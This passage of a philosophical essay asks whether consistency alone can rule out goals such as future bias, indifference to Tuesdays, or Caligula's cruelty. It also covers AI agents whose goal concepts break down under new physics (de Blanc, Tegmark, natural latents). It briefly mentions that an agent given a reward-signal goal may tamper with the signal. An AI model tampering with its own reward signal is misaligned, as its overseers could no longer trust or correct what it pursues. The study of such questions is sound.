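| Wednesday's bet | loses £101 | gains £99 |
| Both bets | loses £2 | loses £2 |

On Monday the four-hour operation is the worse prospect, so she takes a bet that insures her against it. By Wednesday, those four hours would be in the past and would matter to her only as much as 48 minutes of future pain. The hour on Thursday is now the worse prospect, so she insures against that too, and she has lost £2 whichever operation she gets. She would take Monday's bet even if she foresaw this loss, because she would accept Wednesday's bet anyway, and taking only that one would, as she sees it on Monday, leave her £101 poorer in the case where she suffers most.

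The trick needs her aversion to risk as well as her future bias, so one could blame the combination. Dougherty's later argument doesn't involve risk. On Friday, Victoria has to decide whether to spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 units to her, an hour of sunbathing is worth 10, and the discomfort of an hour's mowing counts as −10. Mowing is worth 5 overall, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is past, she divides the weight she gives to its pleasure or discomfort by five, but still values a tidy lawn at 15. Sunbathing is now worth 2, and mowing would have been worth 15 − 2 = 13. She regrets her choice, though she has learned nothing new about either option.

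She also volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank, and decides that five unpleasant hours would be her fair share. After five hours, she reflects that five past hours matter to her only as much as one future hour, so perhaps she hasn't done her share. By that reasoning, she would have to work 25 hours.

This does seem absurd, but Victoria could be glad that the five hours are over without thinking that she has given up less than she planned. Her mistake is to measure her contribution by how she now feels about past pain. The regret about the lawn is harder to explain away, but it is a conflict between her preferences on Friday and on Saturday evening, and those who think rationality requires consistency only among preferences held at the same time need not object to it. Dougherty grants that many people will be more confident that future bias is reasonable than they are in any argument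 against it, and hopes that several arguments together will reduce their confidence.

Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that both sides are mistaken, because future bias is neither rational nor irrational. On this view, we can assess a preference between two experiences only if the person could in principle imagine both from the inside, including every fact the preference depends on, and compare them on that basis. Phillips gives the example of preferring to sit on a round square rather than stand on a round triangle. Someone could tick a box to express this preference, but if she can't imagine either option, it makes no sense to call her choice rational or irrational.

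Future bias depends on the fact that one pain is over, so Phillips's conclusion follows if nobody can imagine from the inside that a pain is over. This has some force, since to imagine a pain from the inside is to imagine it hurting now. But it seems too demanding to require that every relevant fact be imagined this way. Parfit can imagine how the ten hours felt while knowing that they are over, and that seems enough for him to compare them with an hour still to come. Being on a Tuesday doesn't feel like anything either, at least to the man in Chappell's example, yet few people would conclude that his preference is beyond criticism.

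### Whether an arbitrary exception is inconsistent

If it were a formal fault to treat pains differently because of their position in time, future bias would have that fault too. Future bias draws its line at the present, which moves every moment, unlike Martin's Tuesdays. Anyone who thinks Parfit may reasonably hope for the ten hours must say that the present is a better place to draw a line than midnight on Monday. That may be true, but it is a claim about which differences matter.

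Chappell's *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) tries to show that Martin's attitude is incoherent because it is arbitrary. The attitude is ad hoc and treats like cases differently, so Martin's desires would be more coherent if he cared about Tuesdays as he does about other days. A reader of the post replied that if leaving out Tuesdays is ad hoc, so is leaving out other people, then other organisms, and then every emotion besides happiness. By this reasoning, the most uniform attitude would be to have no preferences. Chappell answered that we have to decide which distinctions have "genuine normative significance", and that the one between happiness and misery surely does. That is a reasonable answer, but it no longer criticizes Martin on grounds of coherence alone.

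Smith once hoped that formal requirements could rule out more desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that desires for things in themselves are open to criticism if they are not suitably general, or do not belong to a maximally coherent and unified set. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, objects to a related proposal of Smith's and denies that rational deliberation has to make our desires systematically justifiable. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still thinks that some desires are subject to these requirements, but says that people can meet them and want very different things, so their desires remain arbitrary.

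Generality also depends on the words one uses. Suppose Martin's language has a word, "dain", for pain on any day but Tuesday. He can then say that he wants to avoid dain, without mentioning an exception. In his language, other people have the more complicated goal of avoiding both dain and pain on Tuesdays. A critic who insists that "pain" is the right word for stating goals has to say that "pain", unlike "dain", picks out what matters. Maurice's critics faced the same problem in deciding whether his two ways of staying at home were different outcomes.

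Even a rule that all days must count equally would not require Martin to start caring about pain on Tuesdays, because he would also comply if he stopped caring about pain on the other six days.

The form of his goal isn't unusual either. Suppose Nora wants to prevent all pain except pain that people have freely chosen. Like Martin, she objects to pain in general and makes one exception. Hardly anyone would call her exception arbitrary, because consent, unlike the day of the week, seems to matter.

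## Making as much diamond as possible and other goals whose concepts break down

Anyone with a calendar can tell which pains Martin's exception for Tuesdays covers. Some other goals stop being clear once the agent learns more about the world. Suppose an agent's final goal is for as much of the universe as possible to be diamond. Its ontology, or inventory of what the world is made of, contains indivisible atoms of various kinds. The agent measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that bond to exactly four other carbon atoms. After it learns nuclear physics, its ontology contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no indivisible carbon atoms.

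The goal was consistent before the discovery and still is, because a universe of indivisible atoms is logically possible and the agent could make a great deal of diamond in one. But the goal ranks only states that contain indivisible atoms, and the agent now believes that no such state is real. If the agent interprets the goal literally, no state it can bring about contains diamond, so all of them are equally good. Otherwise, it has to decide what now counts as carbon.

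The diamond example comes from *ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. The example is appealing because diamond seems so easy to define. Common sense suggests that the agent should decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. The article calls this rebinding the utility function and says that nobody has a formula for it.

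Even the commonsense answer leaves open whether the agent would care about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as other carbon but is heavier because its nucleus has eight neutrons, while most carbon nuclei have six. The agent never had to decide this before, because all carbon atoms were alike in its old ontology. The LessWrong article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who has always valued persons, and thought of them as wholes, learns that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts but not others. Even knowing exactly which parts chimpanzees have, that person still has to decide whether they matter.

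An agent could also avoid the problem by never changing its ontology. The article describes one that can only consider universes of classical atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, it would suppose that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and feeding the agent the results. It would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer. It would behave exactly like an agent that believed in quarks but didn't care about any diamond made of them, which is strange but not inconsistent.

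### From four squares to five

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of predicament an ontological crisis. One example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all.

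One could avoid such crises by giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because what counts as an input does not change with the agent's beliefs about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent usually want it to change something outside itself, and an agent that cares about a signal may tamper with the signal.

He proposes a procedure for translating the goal instead. It applies to ontologies with a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state. The old and new ontologies have different states but the same possible actions and observations.

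The procedure looks for a map, φ, from each new state to the old states that correspond to it. The map can be uncertain. For example, a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.7. If U is the agent's old utility function, then

*the utility of a new state = the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.*

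To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict an action's effect directly in the new ontology, or it can translate the present state into the old ontology, make the prediction there and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and so should the corresponding predictions that start from the old ontology. A state and its translation should also lead the agent to expect similar observations. De Blanc measures disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and a program searches for the two maps that make the total smallest.

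De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. He ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the second column shows the best map it found. The last column applies the same map to an agent whose goal was to stand on the third of the four squares.

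| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

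The translation is imperfect because four squares can't fully represent five. Suppose the agent is on the middle of the five squares and moves right, which is certain to take it to square 4. In the old four-square ontology, the middle square becomes a roughly even chance of square 2 or square 3, and moving right changes this to a roughly even chance of square 3 or square 4. Translating this back with de Blanc's second map gives only a 36% chance of the correct square and a 50% chance of the right end.

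### What the old goal did not settle

In the four-square corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end, so an agent that liked being at the end and an agent that liked being three steps from the left had the same utility function. In the five-square corridor, the first should stand on square 5 and the second on square 4. De Blanc mentions square 4 as an answer that stretches plausibility a bit. That is true for an agent that cares about ends, but we can't tell from the old utility function which agent this is.

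His procedure favours square 5 because the agent sees and does the same things there as it did at the old right end. That is a sensible basis for a translation, but an agent could consistently care about distance from the left instead. The same difficulty arises in the last column. The third of the four squares was two steps from the left end and one from the right. The procedure gives full value to the square that is now one step from the right end, and about half as much to the square two steps from the left.

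The procedure also requires further choices. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on how anyone labels their states, and he wants nearly identical structures to match up almost one to one. Both requirements are reasonable, but neither follows from logic. His formula adds errors about movement to errors about observations with equal weight, and a different weighting might yield a different map. The search also found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, so letting the best-scoring one decide what the agent wants needs a justification. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will develop better ones.

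### Keeping warmth after the discovery of particles

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* sets out a default that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes for such cases. When one thing turns out to consist of another, you should by default feel about the second as you felt about the first, unless there is some other reason not to. Suppose people wanted the world to be warm for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because physics contains no heat, only particles that have no temperature. Or they could conclude that warm water is still warm, just as a sock made of threads is still a sock, and that they now know what its warmth consists of. Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction.

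He argues that the despairing reaction mixes a value judgment with the discovery that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. The judgment, which is not a finding of physics, is that only heat of that basic kind would have been worth having.

Yudkowsky supports the rescue by appealing to the confused person's intuitions, and doesn't claim that consistency favours it. In the Arbital article, he compares someone who has stopped caring about warmth with someone who cares about it as particle motion. Both are consistent and neither wants to become like the other, so a confused person who wanted only to be coherent would have no reason to choose either outcome. Yudkowsky suggests that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing. He also suggests asking what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it.

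Some rescues are harder than this one. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire, they would have to decide whether to value both, and they could not settle that using chemistry and physics. People can also value something that exists only in a false theory. Someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have come to value caloric as such. After learning that the theory was false, they could go back to their original feelings about warmth instead of looking for whatever in modern physics most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness was whatever God commands, and then stopped believing in God, could lament the loss, look for the nearest thing to God, or return to the moral feelings they had before adopting the theory. Yudkowsky finds the last option the most appealing but considers all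 three consistent.

His default is formal in one respect, since it would apply equally to someone who wanted the world to be cold. But it is harder to apply formally, because finding the closest replacement for what someone valued requires knowing which similarities count, and that depends on what they valued about it.

### Tegmark's physics challenge

The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that such goals can always be rescued. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes an imaginary AI built to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that they have no souls. Tegmark thinks other goals based on our present understanding of the world, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, might also turn out to be undefined.

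His reason is that, to a physicist, everything is an arrangement of particles. Leaving quantum effects aside, he thinks a well-defined final goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may not have a well-defined end of time, and if the particles reach the desired arrangement earlier, they usually won't stay in it. A function that scored every possible arrangement would also have to score more than a googolplex of them. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody has experience that would help judge them.

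Some quantities can probably be defined exactly in terms of particles. Tegmark mentions entropy, the computing capacity of the universe, and the fraction of matter that belongs to a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. But leaving gravity aside, maximizing entropy would produce a uniform universe in which nothing changes. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

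This asks too much of a final goal. A woman who wants to spend her life playing music has a goal about how several decades go, and no arrangement of particles at the end of time would fulfil it. She also doesn't need an opinion about universes without stars. Her preferences are incomplete, like Grace's preferences about being a cellist or a vet, but she can act on them whenever she can compare her options.

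The soul-saving goal may not become undefined, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a reply that Tegmark (2014) posted on LessWrong. A utility function that counts souls could keep working, but there would be no souls to count in the models of the world that the AI thinks most likely. The AI might then base its choices on unlikely models in which there are hidden souls it can help, much as Clara kept studying geometry when she had almost no hope of squaring the circle. Yudkowsky also noted that people still understood what it is to be happy after they discovered that brains are made of neurons.

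Tegmark agreed that de Blanc's corridor arguably has a clear best answer. But he doubted that anything would count as a solution if a discovery showed a goal to have been "fundamentally confused and undefined beyond repair". Another participant instead expected that a goal would usually have several reinterpretations, with nothing to force the agent to choose any particular one. The original utility function would then never have fully determined what the agent preferred. This describes the corridor and carbon-14 well, and it is a less serious defect than confusion beyond repair.

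Häggström finds four challenges to the orthogonality thesis inconclusive, including Tegmark's, but thinks they justify caution in predicting what an AI would want. That seems fair for Tegmark's argument. The soul-saving AI can keep its goal however much it learns, but the people who gave it that goal could not have predicted from the goal alone what it would do after learning that there are no souls.

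The concept in a goal can break down in three ways. It may refer to nothing, as "soul" does if Tegmark's AI is right. It may be ambiguous between several successors, as "carbon" became after the discovery of neutrons. Or it may have been contradictory all along. If the concept refers to nothing, consistency doesn't rule out the goal or even require repairing it. The AI can't coherently intend to save souls if it believes there are none, but it could still wish that there were some. Ambiguity and contradiction are easier to examine in cases that don't involve machines.

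### Lamps alight everywhere at noon

Olga wants as many lamps as possible, throughout the universe, to be lit at noon Greenwich time on a certain date ten million years from now. That leaves her time to send instructions to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. She assumes that noon in Greenwich on that date is the same moment everywhere in the universe.

According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, there is no such moment. Whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Suppose one person sits on a bench in Greenwich at noon while another walks past in the direction of Andromeda. The events in Andromeda that are simultaneous with their meeting are later for the walker than for the sitter, by

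*v × d / c²*

where v is the walker's speed, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. A walking pace of 1.5 metres per second is 5 billionths of the speed of light. Multiplying this by 2.5 million years gives 0.0125 years, or about four and a half days.

If the lamps in Andromeda burn for only a day, Olga can have them lit at the sitter's noon or at the walker's, but not both. Fuel for a fortnight would cover everyone walking through Greenwich in any direction, but not someone passing through at half the speed of light towards Andromeda, for whom noon in Andromeda comes 1.25 million years later than it does for the sitter.

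How the discovery affects Olga's goal depends on what she had in mind. If she wanted the lamps to be alight at an absolute noon that didn't depend on anyone's motion, her goal refers to nothing, like the goal of saving souls. If she never thought about motion, her goal is ambiguous. She might settle on noon for someone at rest in Greenwich, or she might use cosmic time, which follows the average motion of matter on the largest scales and which cosmologists use to date the history of the universe. Cosmic time might seem the natural choice to a physicist, but not to someone who chose Greenwich because she grew up there.

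Consistency doesn't rule out Olga's goal on either reading. Newtonian physics, which has an absolute noon, describes a logically possible world, so the goal passes the joint satisfiability test. If she believes Einstein, she can't coherently keep intending to light the lamps at an absolute noon, but consistency doesn't determine which noon she should adopt instead. She doesn't need to choose if the lamps have enough fuel for every noon she might adopt.

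### Surviving as two people

Parfit's best-known puzzle about personal identity raises a similar problem for the wish to survive. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that his body and the brains of his two identical brothers are fatally injured. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with Parfit's character and what seem to be memories of his life.

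Put Priya in his place, and suppose that she wants to be alive next year for its own sake. If only one half of her brain had survived the operation, most people would say that she had survived, since real patients have lived on with much of one half missing or destroyed. When both halves survive, it is harder to say what has happened:

1. Each of the two people has as good a claim to be Priya as the other.
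2. She can't be both of them. If she were the same person as each, they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people who can leave the hospital by different doors.
3. Nothing makes her one of them rather than the other.
4. So she is neither, and her wish to be alive next year has failed.

Yet it seems absurd that Priya should die because the second transplant also succeeded. For Parfit, what matters is that someone's memories, character and intentions continue Priya's in the right way, not that this person is identical to her. Both people have this connection to her, so he regards division as about as good as ordinary survival.

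Priya's wish now has at least three possible successors. The numbers show how well each operation would satisfy them.

| What Priya wants | No transplant | One half transplanted | Both halves transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone next year who is Priya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At least one person who continues her mental life | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| As many such people as possible | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In ordinary life nobody has more than one such successor, so all three wants lead to the same choices, and Priya has had no chance to find out which one she has. With the operation, they lead to different choices, just as the fifth square made the end of the corridor a different place from three steps along it.

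If Priya insists on identity, she should pay the surgeon to destroy half of her brain. Few people would take this seriously as advice, but it follows from what she wants. Parfit would tell her that she is paying to remove something harmless, because a second successor takes away nothing that makes survival worth wanting. He may well be right, but his argument relies on a view about what is worth wanting. Priya could reply that she wanted to be there herself, and that two people who remember her are no substitute.

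### A catalogue of catalogues

Olga's and Priya's original goals both describe something possible. Suppose instead that a librarian wants to compile a catalogue of all the catalogues that don't list themselves, and only those. She has to decide whether to include her own. Including it would add a catalogue that lists itself, and leaving it out would omit one that doesn't.

No possible world contains this catalogue, so the librarian's intention fails the joint satisfiability test by itself, as Hobbes's did, though the proof is much simpler than Lindemann's. Consistency therefore excludes this final goal, at least as an intention. But she can easily repair it by listing every *other* catalogue that doesn't list itself. The repaired catalogue would serve her almost as well if she wanted to help readers find things, but it may not satisfy her if she wanted a complete list for its own sake, because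 it still leaves itself out.

Free will may be a more important example. Yudkowsky's Arbital article notes that people think it matters a great deal for moral responsibility, but that it seems impossible to define coherently. Suppose that to be free, a person would have to choose her own character before she had any character to choose with. Then nobody could be free in any possible world, and someone whose final goal was that people be free in this sense would have to give up intending it. Yudkowsky would keep the feelings about responsibility and look for something coherent to attach them to, but an agent who discarded them would be just as consistent.

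### When a concept is guaranteed to carry over

A goal would be safer if its concepts were sure to have counterparts in whatever ontology the agent adopted later. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this is so. (John Wentworth is also the johnswentworth who wrote the toy coherence theorem.) They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who could equally be one agent before and after a scientific revolution. Each explains what happens in two parts of the world by means of a latent, a variable such as temperature that the agent doesn't observe directly. The theorem assumes two conditions:

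- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in the two parts.
- *Mediation*: each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Once you know the latent, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.

Under these conditions, Alice can be certain that the value of Bob's latent fixes the value of hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also meets a third condition:

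- *Redundancy*: either part by itself is enough to work out the value of the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. If Alice's latent is redundant, its value is something the two parts have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine that value too. Conversely, Bob could use the complete state of either part as his latent, since either would satisfy mediation. His latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's in both cases only if each part alone is enough to work hers out.

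Temperature comes close to meeting the conditions. In a container of gas in equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature very precisely from any moderately sized region. Once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about a distant region from the detailed motion of the particles in this one. So quantum physics is less of a problem than it seemed for de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, at least for gases in equilibrium. If the new theory makes the same predictions about the regions and explains how they are connected, it must contain something that determines the temperature almost exactly.

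The "almost" is acceptable because the theorem tolerates small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Usually the same side comes up more often in both batches. If you know only the second batch, your average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that for someone who knows the coin's bias, this uncertainty is at most about 0.12 bits.

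Many concepts have no such guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts of the world have an exact natural latent only if some fact can be worked out from either part alone and the parts are independent given that fact. Two sisters' heights don't meet this condition, because they are connected through shared genes and upbringing, which you can't fully work out from either height.

The guarantee also depends on the old and new theories making the same predictions. A theory without isotopes predicts that two diamonds with the same number of atoms weigh the same, but a diamond made of carbon-14 is about a sixth heavier than one made of ordinary carbon. So if weight is observed, the theorem can't be used to show that the old concept of diamond covers carbon-14 diamonds.

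Even where the theorem applies, it concerns what an agent can work out, not what the agent should care about. Someone who thinks only irreducible heat is worth having could calculate the temperature from the new physics and still see no value in warm water.

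## The consistent tyrant and attempts to refute cruelty by consistency

Someone can also understand suffering perfectly well and want more of it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose one final goal is to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs, plans and preferences all fit together. Philosophers call him the ideally coherent Caligula. Ancient historians describe the real emperor as cruel but also erratic, while this one is always consistent. He ranks his options from best to worst without contradiction, sticks to his plans, and cares about what happens on Tuesdays as much as on other days. If a victim might die too soon, he employs a doctor to keep the victim alive so that the suffering lasts longer.

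Like Martin, Caligula passes the joint satisfiability test. If he believes that it is better for people to suffer, his belief is monstrous but not contradictory.

Anyone who hopes to refute Caligula by consistency alone therefore has to argue that Gibbard's description of him is impossible, because anyone with his goal must also have some other commitment, perhaps without noticing it, that conflicts with the goal. It must also be a commitment he can't give up, since consistency requirements are wide-scope, which means he can satisfy them by dropping either side of a conflict. A tyrant who enjoys torturing prisoners but can't bear to see a dog whipped, for example, could become consistent by ceasing to care about the suffering of dogs. Immanuel Kant, Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard and Michael Smith all looked for a commitment that Caligula has simply because he acts, or because he is rational.

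### Why Street thinks Caligula has reason to torture

Street, who defended indifference to Tuesdays, thinks they will not find one. By the coherence-only standard, Caligula's goal is merely not irrational, but Street also thinks he may have good reason to torture people.

Her view is a form of constructivism, on which facts about reasons depend on what agents value. She holds that something is a reason for me to act if my judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of my other judgments about reasons, according to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions about her article of that name. Caligula judges that a man's screams are a reason to keep torturing him, and nothing else he values counts against that judgment, so the screams are a reason for him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*,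 he might have no reason not to torture people for fun.

Street accepts this because she thinks the alternative is worse, namely the realist view that some reasons hold whatever anyone values. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors to leave descendants. Caring for one's children did that whether or not there was any independent reason to care for them. If independent reasons existed, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Street concludes that there are no such reasons, and that what a person has reason to do depends on the values he starts with.

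Her critics reply that Caligula obviously has a reason not to torture people, so a theory that denies it must be false. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for realism in this way. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes this as the familiar complaint that constructivism allows too many reasons. It pairs this with the complaint that constructivism allows too few, because someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even when he would sacrifice nothing, may turn out not to have one.

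The blog post lists four replies from Street:

- Probably no actual human being meets the conditions for being ideally coherent.
- If we imagined Caligula in full detail, his reasons would seem less strange.
- We don't share his reasons, and we can condemn him.
- We would be within our rights to stop him.

The last two seem right. Soldiers who overthrow a tyrant needn't first show that he has reasoned badly. The second is harder to believe. Imagining Indy in detail made his indifference to Tuesdays seem saner because he might turn out not to suffer, but much of the detail about Caligula would be about his victims, who do suffer.

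Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall, according to a reader's comment on the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*. This lets her say that torture is morally wrong while denying that Caligula has any reason to stop. Some of the resistance to her view may come from taking "he has a reason to torture" to mean "it is all right for him to torture", a claim she need not accept.

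Street's theory may give even an inconsistent tyrant no reason for mercy. The article on indeterminacy describes a diner who judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the salad rather than the soup. Street holds that judgments in such open conflict are not genuine judgments, so they create no reasons. If one belongs to a person's deeper convictions, it prevails, as when someone with a nut allergy cares more about a long life than about a bowl of chilli containing nuts. But the diner holds both of her judgments equally lightly, so she seems to have no reason to eat either dish. An emperor might likewise judge both that he ought to torture a prisoner and that he ought to release him. If he holds both judgments equally lightly, he has no reason to release the prisoner, and if the judgment in favour of torture belongs to his deeper convictions, he has a reason to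 torture him.

### Kant's universal law test

Kantians think the ideally coherent Caligula could not exist. Kant himself argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that you should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. To test a maxim, you imagine a world in which everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, and ask whether you can consistently will both your action and that world.

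One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception, because a world where everyone gets money this way is impossible. Another example is a prosperous man who does others no harm but refuses to help them. A world where nobody helps anyone is possible, and Kant thinks the human race could survive in it. But the man can't will such a world without a contradiction in the will, because he will sometimes need help, and a rational agent wills the means to his own ends.

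The borrower's actual attitudes contain no contradiction. He intends to get the money and believes that the lender will trust him, and both can succeed together. His intention clashes only with a world that he isn't trying to bring about and would not like. His plan works because other people mostly keep their promises. Kant acknowledges that when we violate a duty, we don't will our maxim to be a universal law. We want the opposite law to hold for everyone else, and make an exception for ourselves. He adds that this involves no real contradiction, only a resistance of inclination to reason.

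So the argument depends on the premise that a rational agent may act only on principles he could will for everyone. Caligula can reject this premise, since he can consistently want an exception for himself.

The test might not rule out Caligula's maxim even if he accepted the premise. His maxim is to torture people whenever he enjoys it. A world in which everyone follows that maxim is horrible but conceivable, since torture, unlike a lying promise, doesn't need the victim's trust. In such a world, though, somebody might torture him. Suppose that a thousand of his subjects share his tastes, and that each would inflict 100 hours of agony a year if allowed to. While he is the only torturer, his victims suffer 100 hours a year. If everyone were free to torture, other people would suffer about 100,000 hours a year, even if he were tortured for a few weeks himself. If he cares only about how much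 other people suffer, he would prefer that world and can will his maxim as a universal law.

The philosopher R. M. Hare met the same difficulty with a character he called the fanatic, a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. The consistency test works to some extent on an ordinary bully, because he would hate to be bullied, but it works less well on people whose cruelty is wholehearted.

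Caligula might instead care about doing the torturing himself. Universal torture would then get in his way, and a Kantian could say he can't will his own incapacity. But he could narrow his maxim to "when I am emperor, I will torture people whenever I enjoy it". As a universal law, this allows every emperor to torture, and there is only one at a time. Kantians usually answer that this would not be his real maxim, because the throne isn't what makes torture attractive to him. That is fair, but like Dreier's answer to Maurice, it depends on his psychology, and a man who sincerely thought of cruelty as the privilege of emperors would still pass the universal law test.

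### The charge of emptiness

G. W. F. Hegel objected that Kant's test is empty. He pointed out that a world without property involves no contradiction, so a maxim of theft is contradictory only if we already assume that there should be property.

An example that Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), borrows from Plato makes the charge easier to assess. She compares three maxims:

1. I will keep my weapon, because I want it for myself.
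2. I will refuse to return your weapon, because I want it for myself.
3. I will refuse to return your weapon, because you have gone mad and may hurt someone.

She thinks only the second maxim is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the third, so she concludes that the fault lies in its form, or how the action and purpose fit together. A Hegelian could reply that the first and second maxims differ in who owns the weapon, which depends on rules of ownership. Those rules might be good or bad, and we can't tell which from a maxim's form.

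Korsgaard had answered the charge in an earlier article, *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), by looking for the contradiction in the agent's own purpose. The borrower wants money and makes a false promise to get it. If he wills that everyone do the same, he wills a world where such a promise wouldn't get him the money. The argument assumes only that he wants the money, not that promising is a good institution. This seems to show that the test has some content, at least for actions that, unlike torture, work only because other people refrain from them.

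In *The Sources of Normativity* she separates the categorical imperative, which requires only that an agent act on maxims he can will as laws, from the moral law, which requires maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together. She thinks Kant showed that a free will must act on some law, because it can't choose for no reason, but she concedes that he didn't show whom the law must cover. A person who treats each passing desire as a reason has a law of a kind. So do an egoist, whose law covers the interests of his whole life, and Caligula, who follows his law more strictly than most people follow theirs.

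### From what I need to what others owe me

Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) does not begin by asking agents to make laws for everyone. It begins with what each agent must accept from his own point of view, merely because he acts for purposes. Caligula would reason as follows:

1. I want to make people suffer, so I regard my doing so as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
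2. I can't pursue this purpose, or almost any other, without freedom and a basic level of well-being.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, and other people ought not to take them away.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right, including my victims.

If he accepts all this and goes on torturing people, he contradicts himself. None of the steps assumes that suffering is bad.

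Caligula could try to block step 5 by saying that he has the right because he is emperor. Gewirth has a good answer, which is that Caligula would then have to admit that he would lose the right if he lost the throne. But a deposed Caligula would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so he would claim the right again by the same reasoning. If the first four steps are sound, his claim to the right doesn't depend on his rank.

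The problem comes earlier, in the move from step 3 to step 4. Gewirth argues that if Caligula denies that others ought to leave him free, he must accept that they may interfere with him, and so that he may be without freedom. That contradicts step 3, where he said he must have freedom.

But "must" in step 3 is about what he needs, whereas "ought" in step 4 is about what other people have to do. A chess player may need her opponent to overlook a trap without thinking that he ought to overlook it or that he wrongs her by noticing it. Bernard Williams made the related point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that someone who makes no rule against interference has not thereby made a rule permitting it. He may not be making rules for others at all. Caligula can want his freedom very much and rely on his guards to protect it without thinking that a conspirator who stabs him violates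 his rights.

He does have to accept the weaker claim that his need for freedom gives him a reason to protect it. By the same reasoning, his victims' need gives them a reason to protect theirs. He can agree and still make sure they stay chained. Korsgaard describes this as the standard criticism of Gewirth, and of a similar argument in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*. Consistency can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, but not to treat them as reasons for me. She accepts that the criticism is right about consistency. She adds that even if such arguments worked, they would show only that I have an obligation to myself to treat you well, not an obligation to you.

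### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Her own argument is meant to identify a value that no agent can disown. She starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, they need what she calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Being a mother, a Christian or an emperor can be such an identity.

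1. I can't act unless I treat some of my desires as reasons.
2. I can treat them as reasons only in the light of some practical identity.
3. I need a practical identity because I am human, in the sense of being an animal that reflects on its desires.
4. So my particular identities can matter to me only if it matters that I am human.
5. So if I am to act at all, I must value my own humanity.

Caligula can resign as emperor and find another role, but he can't stop being a creature that needs one.

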